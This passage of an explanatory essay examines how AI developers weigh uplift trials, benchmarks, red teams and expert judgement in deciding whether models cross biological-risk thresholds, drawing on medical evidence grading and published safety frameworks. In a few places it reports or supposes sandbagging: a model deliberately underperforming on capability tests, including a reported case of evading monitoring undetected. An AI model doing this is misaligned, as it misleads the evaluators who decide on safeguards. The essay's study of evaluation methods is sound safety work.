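### The case for uplift studies

When a signal has no track record, the developer can instead weight it by how directly it measures the risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues for putting uplift first and proposes *harmful capability uplift* as a core safety metric. This is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with a model beyond what conventional tools already allow. Developers' own commitments also concern uplift. OpenAI, for example, asks whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance". An uplift study measures people's success against a baseline, whereas a benchmark score shows only what the model can do by itself.

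The paper proposes adding a test of the model alone to the usual comparison of people with and without the model. This test shows whether the people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's output. The main result is a ratio, U, of the performance of people with the model to that of people without it. If U is 1, the model adds nothing. If nobody can succeed without the model, U is infinite, which the paper treats as a reason for the closest scrutiny. The ratio can mislead when used alone. An increase in the success rate from 1% to 5% gives a U of 5, while an increase from 40% to 80% gives a U of only 2 but adds ten times as many successful people.

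Uplift studies take months, so the paper also suggests using past studies to learn how well benchmark scores predict U. The developer could then estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmarks and run a human trial only when the estimate was worrying. This would give benchmarks a measured record, but only for predicting the results of uplift studies, so any faults those studies share would carry over into the estimates.

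### How medicine ranks evidence

Doctors also have to combine very different kinds of evidence, and many guideline writers use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that randomised trials start at high. Non-randomised studies start at low, because people who receive a treatment may differ in other ways from those who don't. Studies with no comparison group almost always drop to very low.

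Reviewers then lower the rating for poor design, for instance if the people measuring the results knew who had received the treatment, or if many participants dropped out. They also lower it for imprecise or inconsistent results and for signs that researchers left unfavorable studies unpublished. They can raise the rating of a well-run non-randomized study that finds a very large effect.

Another reason to lower a rating is *indirectness*. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, define it as a mismatch between the patients, treatment, comparison or outcome in the question and those in the available studies. They worry most about surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the result that patients care about. An uplift study that grades written plans uses a surrogate, because the threshold is about people making and deploying a weapon.

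By these rules, a randomised uplift study would start at high, and a red-team exercise would end up at very low as evidence of what the model adds, because it has no comparison group. But Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that almost never occur without the treatment. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy needed no control group to show how often the procedure perforates the bowel, because perforation rarely happens by itself. Similarly, if novices practically never complete a task unaided, a red team of novices who complete it with the model is strong evidence even without a control group.

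Under GRADE, indirect evidence can be rated above direct evidence. One review asked whether mechanical or biological heart valves cause more bleeding in patients on dialysis. Studies that compared the two valves directly in these patients provided only very low certainty evidence. Mechanical valves require long-term blood thinners, so the reviewers turned to five randomised trials in other patients, in which the blood thinner warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. Even after lowering the rating for indirectness, the reviewers had moderate certainty that mechanical valves cause more bleeding, two levels above the rating for the direct studies.

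A second case resembles a developer relying on an uplift study of an older model. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised it much less effectively. The organisation's panel had no trials against omicron, but it judged the old ones to be very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. A sharp rise in a new model's benchmark scores could similarly outweigh a reassuring trial of its predecessor.

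GRADE shows that a reviewer can treat directness as one of several qualities of evidence, though it doesn't turn ratings into numerical weights. When certainty is low, the true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate. A developer that lowers its rating of a reassuring uplift study should therefore become less sure that the model is safe.

### When the direct study is the weaker one

Small samples are the most obvious weakness of real uplift studies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* reports that one of Anthropic's trials had only eight people in each group and another had ten. OpenAI's had 25 and found a U of 1.15, which was not statistically significant. The paper argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so researchers should recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a U of 5.

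The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Suppose one novice in ten would succeed unaided. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a fivefold increase with 95% probability takes about 32 people in each group, and detecting a doubling takes about 330. With 20 people in each group, as in the hypothetical case, a trial would miss even a tripling about two times out of three, so finding no significant effect in a trial that small is weak evidence of safety. The paper recommends that researchers who find no significant effect also test whether their data rule out an effect large enough to matter.

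A larger sample would not fix a study with the wrong participants or too little time. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* notes that results from testing a new operation at a highly specialised centre apply only indirectly to less experienced hospitals. Zhang proposes describing attackers by technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Any uplift study fixes all six, even if unintentionally. Undergraduates who work alone for an afternoon may be reasonable stand-ins for the people CB-1 describes, apart from the short time, but they are poor stand-ins for the well-funded team of recent PhDs that CB-2 describes. The same study can therefore deserve a large weight for one threshold and almost none for another.

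### Shrinkage towards equal weights

Weights estimated from short records contain a lot of error, and weights based on directness rest on judgement. A developer that finds equal weights too crude can compromise through *shrinkage*, which moves each weight part of the way towards equality. With n signals,

final weight = λ × proposed weight + (1 − λ) × 1/n

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the developer keeps the proposed weights, and at 0 it uses equal ones.

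For two forecasts, the earlier result about estimation error also gives the best λ. Let d be the distance between the best weight and one half, and e the typical error of an estimated weight that is right on average. The extra error from imperfect weights is proportional to λ²e² + (1 − λ)²d², which is smallest when

λ = d² / (d² + e²)

If d and e are equal, the best λ is one half, and the extra error is half as large as with either the estimated weights or equal ones. If the estimate's typical error is twice d, the best λ falls to 0.2. The developer won't know d or e exactly, but it may not need to, because when they are equal, any λ between 0 and 1 does better than both extremes.

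Shrinkage also keeps weights more stable. With a λ of one half, the ice-sheet experts whose weights swung between 0 and 1 would have had weights between 0.025 and 0.525. When weights are based on directness, nobody can calculate e from data, but disagreement among specialists could be a rough guide. The more their proposed weights differ, the closer to equal the final weights should be.

### Unequal weights in the hypothetical case

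Suppose the developer values directness and gives the benchmarks a weight of 0.1, the red team 0.2, the expert panel 0.2 and the uplift study 0.5. The combined probability is

0.1 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.275

or about 0.28, compared with 0.41 for equal weights. Other developers could defend quite different weights.

| Reason for the weights | Benchmarks | Red team | Expert panel | Uplift study | Combined probability |
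|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong preference for directness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Moderate preference for directness | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Moderate preference, shrunk halfway to equality | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.34 |
| No preference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Low weight for the small trial, high for the large question sets | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

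The evidence is the same in every row, but the result more than doubles from the first to the last. If the developer required safeguards above 0.40, only the last two rows would trigger them. As with groups, the developer should therefore fix its weights in advance and publish the results that other reasonable weights would give.

The right weight for the uplift study also depends on how the developer reached its figure of 0.10. If the developer read too much into the trial's unclear result, a weight of 0.5 lets that mistake dominate the combined figure. The more cautious figure of 0.25, which already allows for the small sample, would give a combined figure of 0.35 with the same weights. Reducing the study's weight because of the small sample as well would count that weakness twice.

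Because the benchmarks have a weight of only 0.1, even alarming results have little influence. If the benchmarks proved that the model had crossed the threshold, their figure would rise from 0.85 to 1, but the combined probability would rise only from 0.275 to 0.29.

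## Letting the most alarming signal decide

Averaging the signals with equal weights can also hide an alarming one. Suppose a red team obtains a complete plan that specialists think would work, and the developer gives that signal a probability of 0.95 and the other three 0.05 each. The mean is 0.275, so with a cut-off of 0.40 the developer would release the model without further safeguards. Under the *any-alarm rule*, the developer would treat the threshold as crossed on the red team's result alone.

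One argument for the rule is that a model is dangerous if it can help an attacker by any route. One route that demonstrably works is therefore enough to show that the model is dangerous, and three reassuring tests may not have covered that route. This argument is much more persuasive when the alarm comes from a real demonstration, such as novices using the model to complete a hard laboratory task that they could not do unaided, than when it comes from a high score on multiple-choice questions. The other argument is that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could be far worse than putting safeguards on a harmless one.

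### The probability at which to act

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If the developer does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. If it applies safeguards, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, assuming that they work and that their cost matters only when the model didn't need them. Acting is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which means when

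p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act at any probability above 1/51, or about 2%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A cut-off of 0.40 would suit a developer who thinks a miss is only one and a half times as bad.

Nobody has measured the real ratio, and 50 is only an illustration. A miss might lead to a pandemic, but many dangerous models would never be used by a capable attacker.

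In the hypothetical case, all four signals are above 2%, including the uplift study at 0.10. The lowest combined probability, about 0.23, came from the weights that strongly favored directness. So if a developer thinks a miss is more than about three and a half times as bad as a false alarm, every set of weights considered so far leads to safeguards, and the argument over weights hardly matters in this case.

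Missing a dangerous capability may do more harm than a false alarm, but that only supports a low cut-off, which a developer can use with any method of combining signals. If the developer requires safeguards whenever the mean of four signals is above 2%, one signal above 8% is enough, even if the other three are at zero. The mean then works much like a rule that lets any single alarm decide. Averaging log-odds can still let three very confident reassurances cancel a strong alarm. For example, one signal at 85% and three at 0.1% give a combined probability of 0.9%, which is below the cut-off.

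### Four tests, four rules

The any-alarm rule is easiest to study with yes-or-no tests. Suppose a developer has four tests with independent errors, and each wrongly flags 10% of safe models and misses 30% of dangerous ones. A safe model passes all four with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the any-alarm rule wrongly flags the other 34%. A dangerous model goes unflagged only if all four tests miss it, which happens with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

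Under the opposite policy, an all-must-agree rule, the developer treats the threshold as crossed only if every test raises an alarm. The developer could also require two or three alarms. The last column of the table shows the average loss per model, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 50, and assuming one model in ten is dangerous.

| Alarms required | False alarms | Misses | Average cost |
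|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any one | 34% | 0.8% | 0.35 |
| At least two | 5.2% | 8.4% | 0.47 |
| At least three | 0.4% | 35% | 1.74 |
| All four | 0.01% | 76% | 3.80 |

The any-alarm rule has the lowest average loss here, even though it wrongly flags a third of safe models. But if only one model in fifty were dangerous, requiring two alarms would give an average loss of 0.13 per model, compared with 0.34 for the any-alarm rule. The two rules have the same average loss when about 7% of models are dangerous.

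A reassuring test result is also evidence. Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by seven, because dangerous models set it off 70% of the time and safe ones 10%. Each reassuring result divides the odds by three, so one alarm and three reassuring results together cut the odds to about a quarter of what they were. A developer who put the probability of danger at 10% before testing would end at 2.8%, which is above the 2% cut-off, and should act on the single alarm. One who started at 5% would end at 1.3% and should not. Acting on any single alarm is therefore a good shortcut when danger was already fairly likely before testing, but a developer who thinks danger very unlikely needs more than one alarm of this quality.

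If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, the any-alarm rule gives fewer false alarms, because the false alarms fall on the same few safe models. It also misses more dangerous models, because the other tests will probably miss a model that one test misses. In the extreme case, all four tests make exactly the same mistakes, and every rule in the table gives 10% false alarms and 30% misses, the same as a single test. The 0.8% miss rate is the figure that depends most on the tests being independent. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a dangerous model held back its abilities in all four tests, the any-alarm rule would miss at least 10% of dangerous models.

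### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies whose models are still well behind the best, uses a version of the any-alarm rule. A company that adopts the policy assumes that its model poses no catastrophic risk only while three conditions hold. The model must score below a set level on every listed general benchmark, in areas such as mathematics and programming. It must also score below a set level on every benchmark for dangerous skills. And the company must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

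METR leaves most of the levels blank for the company to fill in, but advises setting them well below the scores of human experts and leading models. For one suggested biology test, on laboratory protocols, it lists reference scores of 79% for human experts and 73% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

After an alarm at this stage, the company must assess the model more thoroughly, but it doesn't yet have to treat the model as dangerous. It looks for tasks that an attacker would need the model to do and that the model cannot do, even after a serious effort to make it succeed, which may include further training and better tools. A committee and an outside organization then decide which dangerous capabilities the evidence rules out. If they can't rule one out, the company must apply the corresponding safeguards or halt development and deployment until those are in place.

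In the second stage, one reassuring result can outweigh many alarming ones, provided that the task the model failed is essential. A high benchmark score doesn't help an attacker who cannot get past that step. Evaluators still treat uncertainty as a reason for concern.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the stronger safeguards that it now links to CB-1. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that its policy then required them if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without these protections.

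Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives the results for both models. The results show how a company can be cautious without treating every alarm as decisive.

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Uplift trial with written weapons plans | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
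| Long virology task 2 | Same as for task 1 | 72% | 64% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Matches the experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Does at least as well as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Designs workable DNA fragments that also evade screening | No | No |

Consultants from Deloitte also spent three days red-teaming the models. They reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of acquiring a biological weapon, but found that both models still made critical errors.

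A strict any-alarm rule would have flagged both models, because both beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had judged to be safely below the threshold, had also beaten them. Anthropic therefore regarded the test as saturated, meaning that scores were too high to distinguish between models, and cleared Sonnet 4 anyway. Sonnet 4's scores on the two long virology tasks didn't rule the capability out either, but fell in a middle zone that called for more evaluation, and Anthropic relied on the weaker results from the red team and the uplift trial.

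For Opus 4, Anthropic gave more weight to uncertainty. The model's uplift ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but the company considered it too close to the limit to be reassuring. The trial was small, and the control group's average score was 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If that average had been 12%, the ratio would have been above 5.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, point out that the upper limit, set at five times the control group's 25%, was 125%. If scores couldn't go above 100%, no model could have reached that limit, and testing against it would have added no protection under an any-alarm rule.

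Anthropic based the decision only partly on the test results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even if it had not shown that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they became essential and to start improving them in practice. Opus 4's results then gave it further reasons for caution. Anthropic expected the new filters to block some legitimate requests and moderately increase its computing costs, and it said that it might remove the protections if further evaluation showed that the model didn't need them.

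Ho and Berg think the decision was largely justified. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they also thought the existing tests were too limited to rule it out. Their argument is about the burden of proof and doesn't require treating any particular result as an alarm.

### When alarms stop being informative

The any-alarm rule produces more false alarms as a developer adds tests. With ten independent tests like those in the earlier example, 65% of safe models would set off at least one alarm, and with twenty, 88% would. Ho and Berg counted ten biological risk evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. If all these tests had the same error rates, the company with ten tests would be nearly twice as likely to get a false alarm on a safe model, simply because it ran more tests. A developer could compensate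 by raising the threshold for an alarm on each test. But to keep the overall false alarm rate at 10% with ten tests, it would have to cut each test's rate to about 1%, and each test would then miss more of the dangerous models.

Saturated benchmarks are a more serious problem. Ho and Berg found that AI models now outscore experts on most of the public biology benchmarks they examined. They argue that a low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that it is unclear what a high score means. Once every new model scores high on a test, an any-alarm rule that includes it will flag every new model, and testing will no longer affect whether the developer applies the safeguards.

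Anthropic (2026) describes this problem in a post introducing the third version of its safety policy. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It applied safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

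A developer can stop using a saturated benchmark, as Anthropic in effect did for Sonnet 4. This is reasonable if the benchmark also flags older models that people have good reason to think are harmless. But if the developer is free to discard an alarm after seeing it, it is no longer following the rule that any single alarm is decisive. The developer should at least state in advance what would make a test obsolete, and replace an obsolete test with a harder one.

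The rule also gives developers a reason to test less. An additional test can trigger safeguards but can never remove the need for them, so a company that wants to avoid safeguards does best to run few tests. Under equal weighting, a company can instead dilute an alarm by adding tests it expects to be reassuring. Ho and Berg note that AI companies may already have an incentive to test too little or underreport their findings. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

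Someone other than the developer could set the list of required tests, and the developer could treat a missing test as an alarm. The developer would then gain nothing by leaving out a test. METR's template partly addresses this problem by requiring the company to publish its benchmark scores and consult an outside auditor, but the company can still change the list through its own update process.

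### Testing in stages

Many of these objections are weaker if an alarm leads to a better test, as in METR's template, instead of directly to safeguards. A developer can then tolerate many false alarms in the first stage, because each one only requires the time and money for another test. But the second test can miss a dangerous capability that the first one detected, which is the kind of error the any-alarm rule was supposed to prevent.

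Suppose the developer runs the four tests from the earlier example, follows any alarm with a larger study, and applies safeguards only if the study also flags the model. The study independently flags 10% of safe models and misses 10% of dangerous ones. False alarms fall from 34% to 3.4%, but misses rise from 0.8% to 10.7%. If errors are weighted as before and one model in ten is dangerous, the average loss rises from 0.35 to 0.57, even without counting the resources the study uses. The developer would do better to apply safeguards after any alarm from the four tests.

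Now suppose the developer reads the same study more cautiously and clears a model only if the result is clearly reassuring. The study might then flag 30% of safe models but miss only 2% of dangerous ones. Overall, the developer would flag 10.3% of safe models and miss 2.8% of dangerous ones, and the average loss would fall to 0.23. In this example, a second stage is useful only if an unclear result means the model isn't cleared, which is the default in METR's template.

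The default is likely to matter often. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get stronger evidence than the quick tests provide, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer waiting for the second stage therefore needs to decide which safeguards apply in the meantime.

### Intermediate warning levels

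Another response is to add thresholds below companies' current ones. An essay from June 2026, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, argues that thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 bias verdicts towards "not crossed" because they describe the end of a long process. A company can conclude that a model hasn't crossed CB-2 by pointing to a single missing or uncertain step, whereas concluding that it has requires evidence that the model can help with nearly everything from design to deployment. Companies cannot ethically test the whole process, so some uncertainty will always remain. The essay's example is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below CB-2 but still added protections for.

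In practice, such a company is close to using an all-must-agree rule, which has a very high rate of misses. But the argument is stronger for uncertain steps than for missing ones. A company has a good reason for a verdict of "not crossed" if it has shown that the model fails at something every attacker would need, but not if it merely hasn't tested that step. A tilted procedure can also still reach the right verdict. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls below CB-2.

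The essay proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels for progress on particular bottlenecks. The triggers would be results that companies can collect, such as how quickly people in an uplift trial finish a task or how much a human has to correct the model's work. Companies would commit to the triggers before testing, leaving less room to explain away a worrying result. Once a model reached a warning level, the company would have to justify *not* adding protections. The essay doesn't specify the levels, and its author admits to lacking the expertise to do so.

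The earlier formula helps explain why several levels of response could be better than one. Suppose extra monitoring is a tenth as burdensome as full filters and would prevent half the harm from a dangerous model. If a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary set of filters, monitoring is worthwhile when the model has more than about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. With monitoring in place, less harm remains for the filters to prevent, so the probability that justifies adding them rises from 2% to 3.8%. A developer can therefore respond to a weak alarm with monitoring alone, instead of ignoring it or imposing every restriction at once.

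Google DeepMind adopted something similar in April 2026, when it added Tracked Capability Levels to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, these levels trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the company's main kind of threshold. Anthropic has suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for AI that automates research, but its policy doesn't suggest this for biological weapons.

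In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts generally supported separate thresholds for deciding when a system needs further scrutiny and when it needs more safeguards, but they were uncertain how many tiers there should be.

Even with intermediate levels, which make false alarms less disruptive, a company that sets ten triggers has ten chances of a false alarm. If one trigger is a benchmark that every new model passes, the lowest warning level will soon be permanent. The company must also decide what to do when a trial shows that novices finish a task much faster with the model, but a red team finds the model's advice full of critical errors. It could let the trial alone trigger the warning, or ask people to weigh the two results together.

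## Judging the evidence as a whole

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both ask people to weigh such results together. Both companies set alarm levels for some tests in advance, but neither publishes a formula for turning the results into a verdict. Anthropic also relied on holistic judgement to reach its close verdict on Claude Mythos 5.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes automated tests, called scalable evaluations, that the company runs on a model before release. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Testers use the model's most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because attackers may later find better ways to use the model.

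Staff then compile a Capabilities Report with the scores and anything that should affect how people interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, which has three options. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it can decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside organisation.

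A high score therefore prompts discussion but doesn't decide the outcome. According to OpenAI, the determination "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company gives the soundness of the test methods as an example of such evidence. It doesn't explain how much to discount a score when the test method is weak, or which result should prevail if a deep dive contradicts the automated tests.

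The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI still uses this procedure. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published at the same time to meet Californian and European rules, repeats the wording about holistic judgement. It adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. It also reports that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold, even without direct evidence, because the company couldn't rule out that it had. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records one such decision from July 2025, to treat the product as High capability in biology and chemistry.

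### The biological verdict on GPT-6.2

By November 2026, OpenAI's wording was firmer. It "determined" that two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry, according to the passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI stated this determination in part of one sentence, without a probability. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts the biological evidence under three headings: tests for High, tests for Critical, and "additional informational assessments".

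It was harder to judge whether either model had also reached Critical. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. The evidence was mixed. Mowshowitz reads the card's results as a slight fall on the tests for High and a small net gain on those for Critical. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator SecureBio, found that Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, three points more than its predecessor, but did worse on a test of molecular biology and on one of highly specialised biological knowledge.

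Some of the other evidence would have been hard to put into a formula. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card on a simulation in which Astra had to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work alone. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be worrying. The company also invited two leading pandemic scientists to look for dangerous ideas with a version of Astra without safeguards. The scientists concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats.

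That conclusion is reassuring, but it bears less directly on the Critical threshold than it seems to. The scientists used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge, whereas the threshold concerns what the model could do for an expert. Someone weighing the evidence as a whole can allow for this difference, but another reader could take the same conclusion as strong proof of safety, and nothing in the procedure would show which reading had prevailed. Mowshowitz thought the models probably didn't belong at Critical, but was not confident.

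### Google DeepMind's procedure

Google DeepMind tests its models with "early warning evaluations". For each Critical Capability Level, it defines an alert threshold, which may draw on experts' assessments as well as test scores. The threshold should trigger an alert when a model may still be below the level but could reach it before the next full assessment.

After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the level, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response, usually safeguards. If the assessors judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the level, they may update the alert threshold instead. That is sensible if the threshold was too cautious, but it also allows the company to raise a threshold because a model has crossed it, much as a developer might discard a benchmark because a model scored too high on it.

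If the assessors conclude that a model has not reached any capability level, Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable and can release the model. The company describes its assessments as "holistic" (Google DeepMind, 2025) and concedes in its 2026 framework that they will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall, but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

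### What people can notice

The best reason to rely on judgement is that people can notice things nobody thought to include in a formula. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

In a capability assessment, the exceptional fact that a formula misses may be a faulty test. Less than three weeks after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. Those questions were unrelated to weapons, but a formula would treat a similarly faulty virology score like any other score. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests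 without being detected. A slightly lower biology score might therefore mean that a model is less capable or that it is holding back, a worry Mowshowitz raised about GPT-6.2. A simple formula would count the lower score as evidence that the model is less dangerous in either case.

Reading a model's outputs can also change what a number means. In one test, SecureBio asked models to help DNA orders get past screening for dangerous sequences. With the external filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. In some outputs, though, it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help. SecureBio judged that this could reduce the direct risk, but that the same advice might still work for a dangerous sequence. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request.

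People can also recognise when a weakness is decisive. Suppose the red team in the hypothetical case finds that the model always gives wrong advice on a step no attacker can avoid. The developer lowers the red team's figure from 0.40 to 0.05. Under equal weighting, the combined probability falls only from 0.41 to 0.33, because the red team's figure has a quarter of the weight. Someone who understood why the step was essential would lower the combined probability much further.

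### Experts against formulas

Meehl offered the broken leg as an exception. In the same book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, he reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical rule, on questions such as who would do well in training or return to prison. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, experts were substantially better in 6 to 16%, and the two did about equally well in the rest. The gap remained when the experts were more experienced, and it was wider when their evidence included interviews. A vivid red-team transcript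 could perhaps mislead a committee in the same way.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) examined how well employers and universities choose people. Assessments of job applicants had a correlation of 0.44 with later performance when a formula combined the information, but only 0.28 when experts combined it in their heads, even though many of the experts knew the job and the organisation well.

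Inconsistency is probably part of the explanation, since the same person may weigh the same facts differently on different days. If experts' judgements had a correlation of about 0.64 with the formula's predictions, and their departures from it were unrelated to how people later performed, that alone would reduce the correlation with performance from 0.44 to 0.28.

Experts may also see "broken-leg" exceptions where there are none. Suppose a formula gives the right verdict on 90 of 100 models. Reviewers spot four real faults and correct those verdicts. They also overrule the formula on ten other models, but it was right about nine of them. In total, the reviewers correct five errors and introduce nine, so only 86 verdicts are right.

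This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier illustration, reviewers should overrule a verdict of "not crossed" whenever they think the chance of danger is above about 2%. They should overrule "crossed" only if they are more than 98% sure that the model is safe. A developer could let reviewers add safeguards on a reasonable suspicion but require very strong evidence before they remove any. OpenAI does something similar when it treats some models as High because it can't rule that level out.

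### When nobody learns the outcome

Defenders of holistic judgement can reply that Meehl and his successors studied repeated cases with known outcomes. A hospital treats hundreds of similar patients and later learns who recovered, and an employer eventually finds out who was good at the job. Researchers could use such records to build and check a formula, but an AI developer has no comparable record of its past models.

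This is a good objection to any formula whose weights come from past data. It is weaker against Dawes's simple sums, which need such data only to set a cut-off. The lack of outcome data is also a problem for experts. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed that it can be trusted only when the situation is regular enough to be predictable and people have had the chance to learn its patterns through practice and feedback. A committee that never finds out whether its verdicts were right gets very little useful feedback. So the objection shows that the old studies can't settle the matter for AI, but not that experts would do better than a formula.

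Researchers can also build a formula without outcome data by fitting it to experts' judgements. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality-test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple weighted formula to each clinician's judgements. Most of these formulas matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinicians' judgements did, because the formulas applied each clinician's approach more consistently.

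A developer could ask its advisory committee to judge fifty invented sets of test results, then work out the weights that best reproduce the committee's judgments. The resulting formula would copy any bias the members share and wouldn't account for a faulty test, so the developer shouldn't use it to make the decision. But it would be a useful check. If the committee's verdict on a real model differed from the formula's result, the members should be able to name a fact the formula leaves out that justifies the difference.

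### Safety cases

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation make their judgements easier to inspect by writing a *safety case*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For an AI model, the argument may be that it can't do the dangerous thing, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. A verdict that a model hasn't crossed a threshold like CB-1 requires the first kind of argument.

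In the hypothetical case, the developer might want to argue that the model can't significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A. The tests drew out the model's full ability | Testers used a version with few refusals and several prompting methods | The model may have held back in every test |
| B. Novices achieve little more with the model than without it | The uplift study found no clear difference | The study was too small to rule out a real difference |
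| C. The model fails at a step that every attacker needs | Eight biologists did not get a complete plan | Nobody has shown that the missing steps are essential |

The conclusion requires claim A and at least one of claims B and C. Neither B nor C is secure on the current evidence, so the developer can't show that the model is below the threshold, even though three of the four signals were below 0.5. A larger trial would help support B, and a focused test of the missing steps would help support C.

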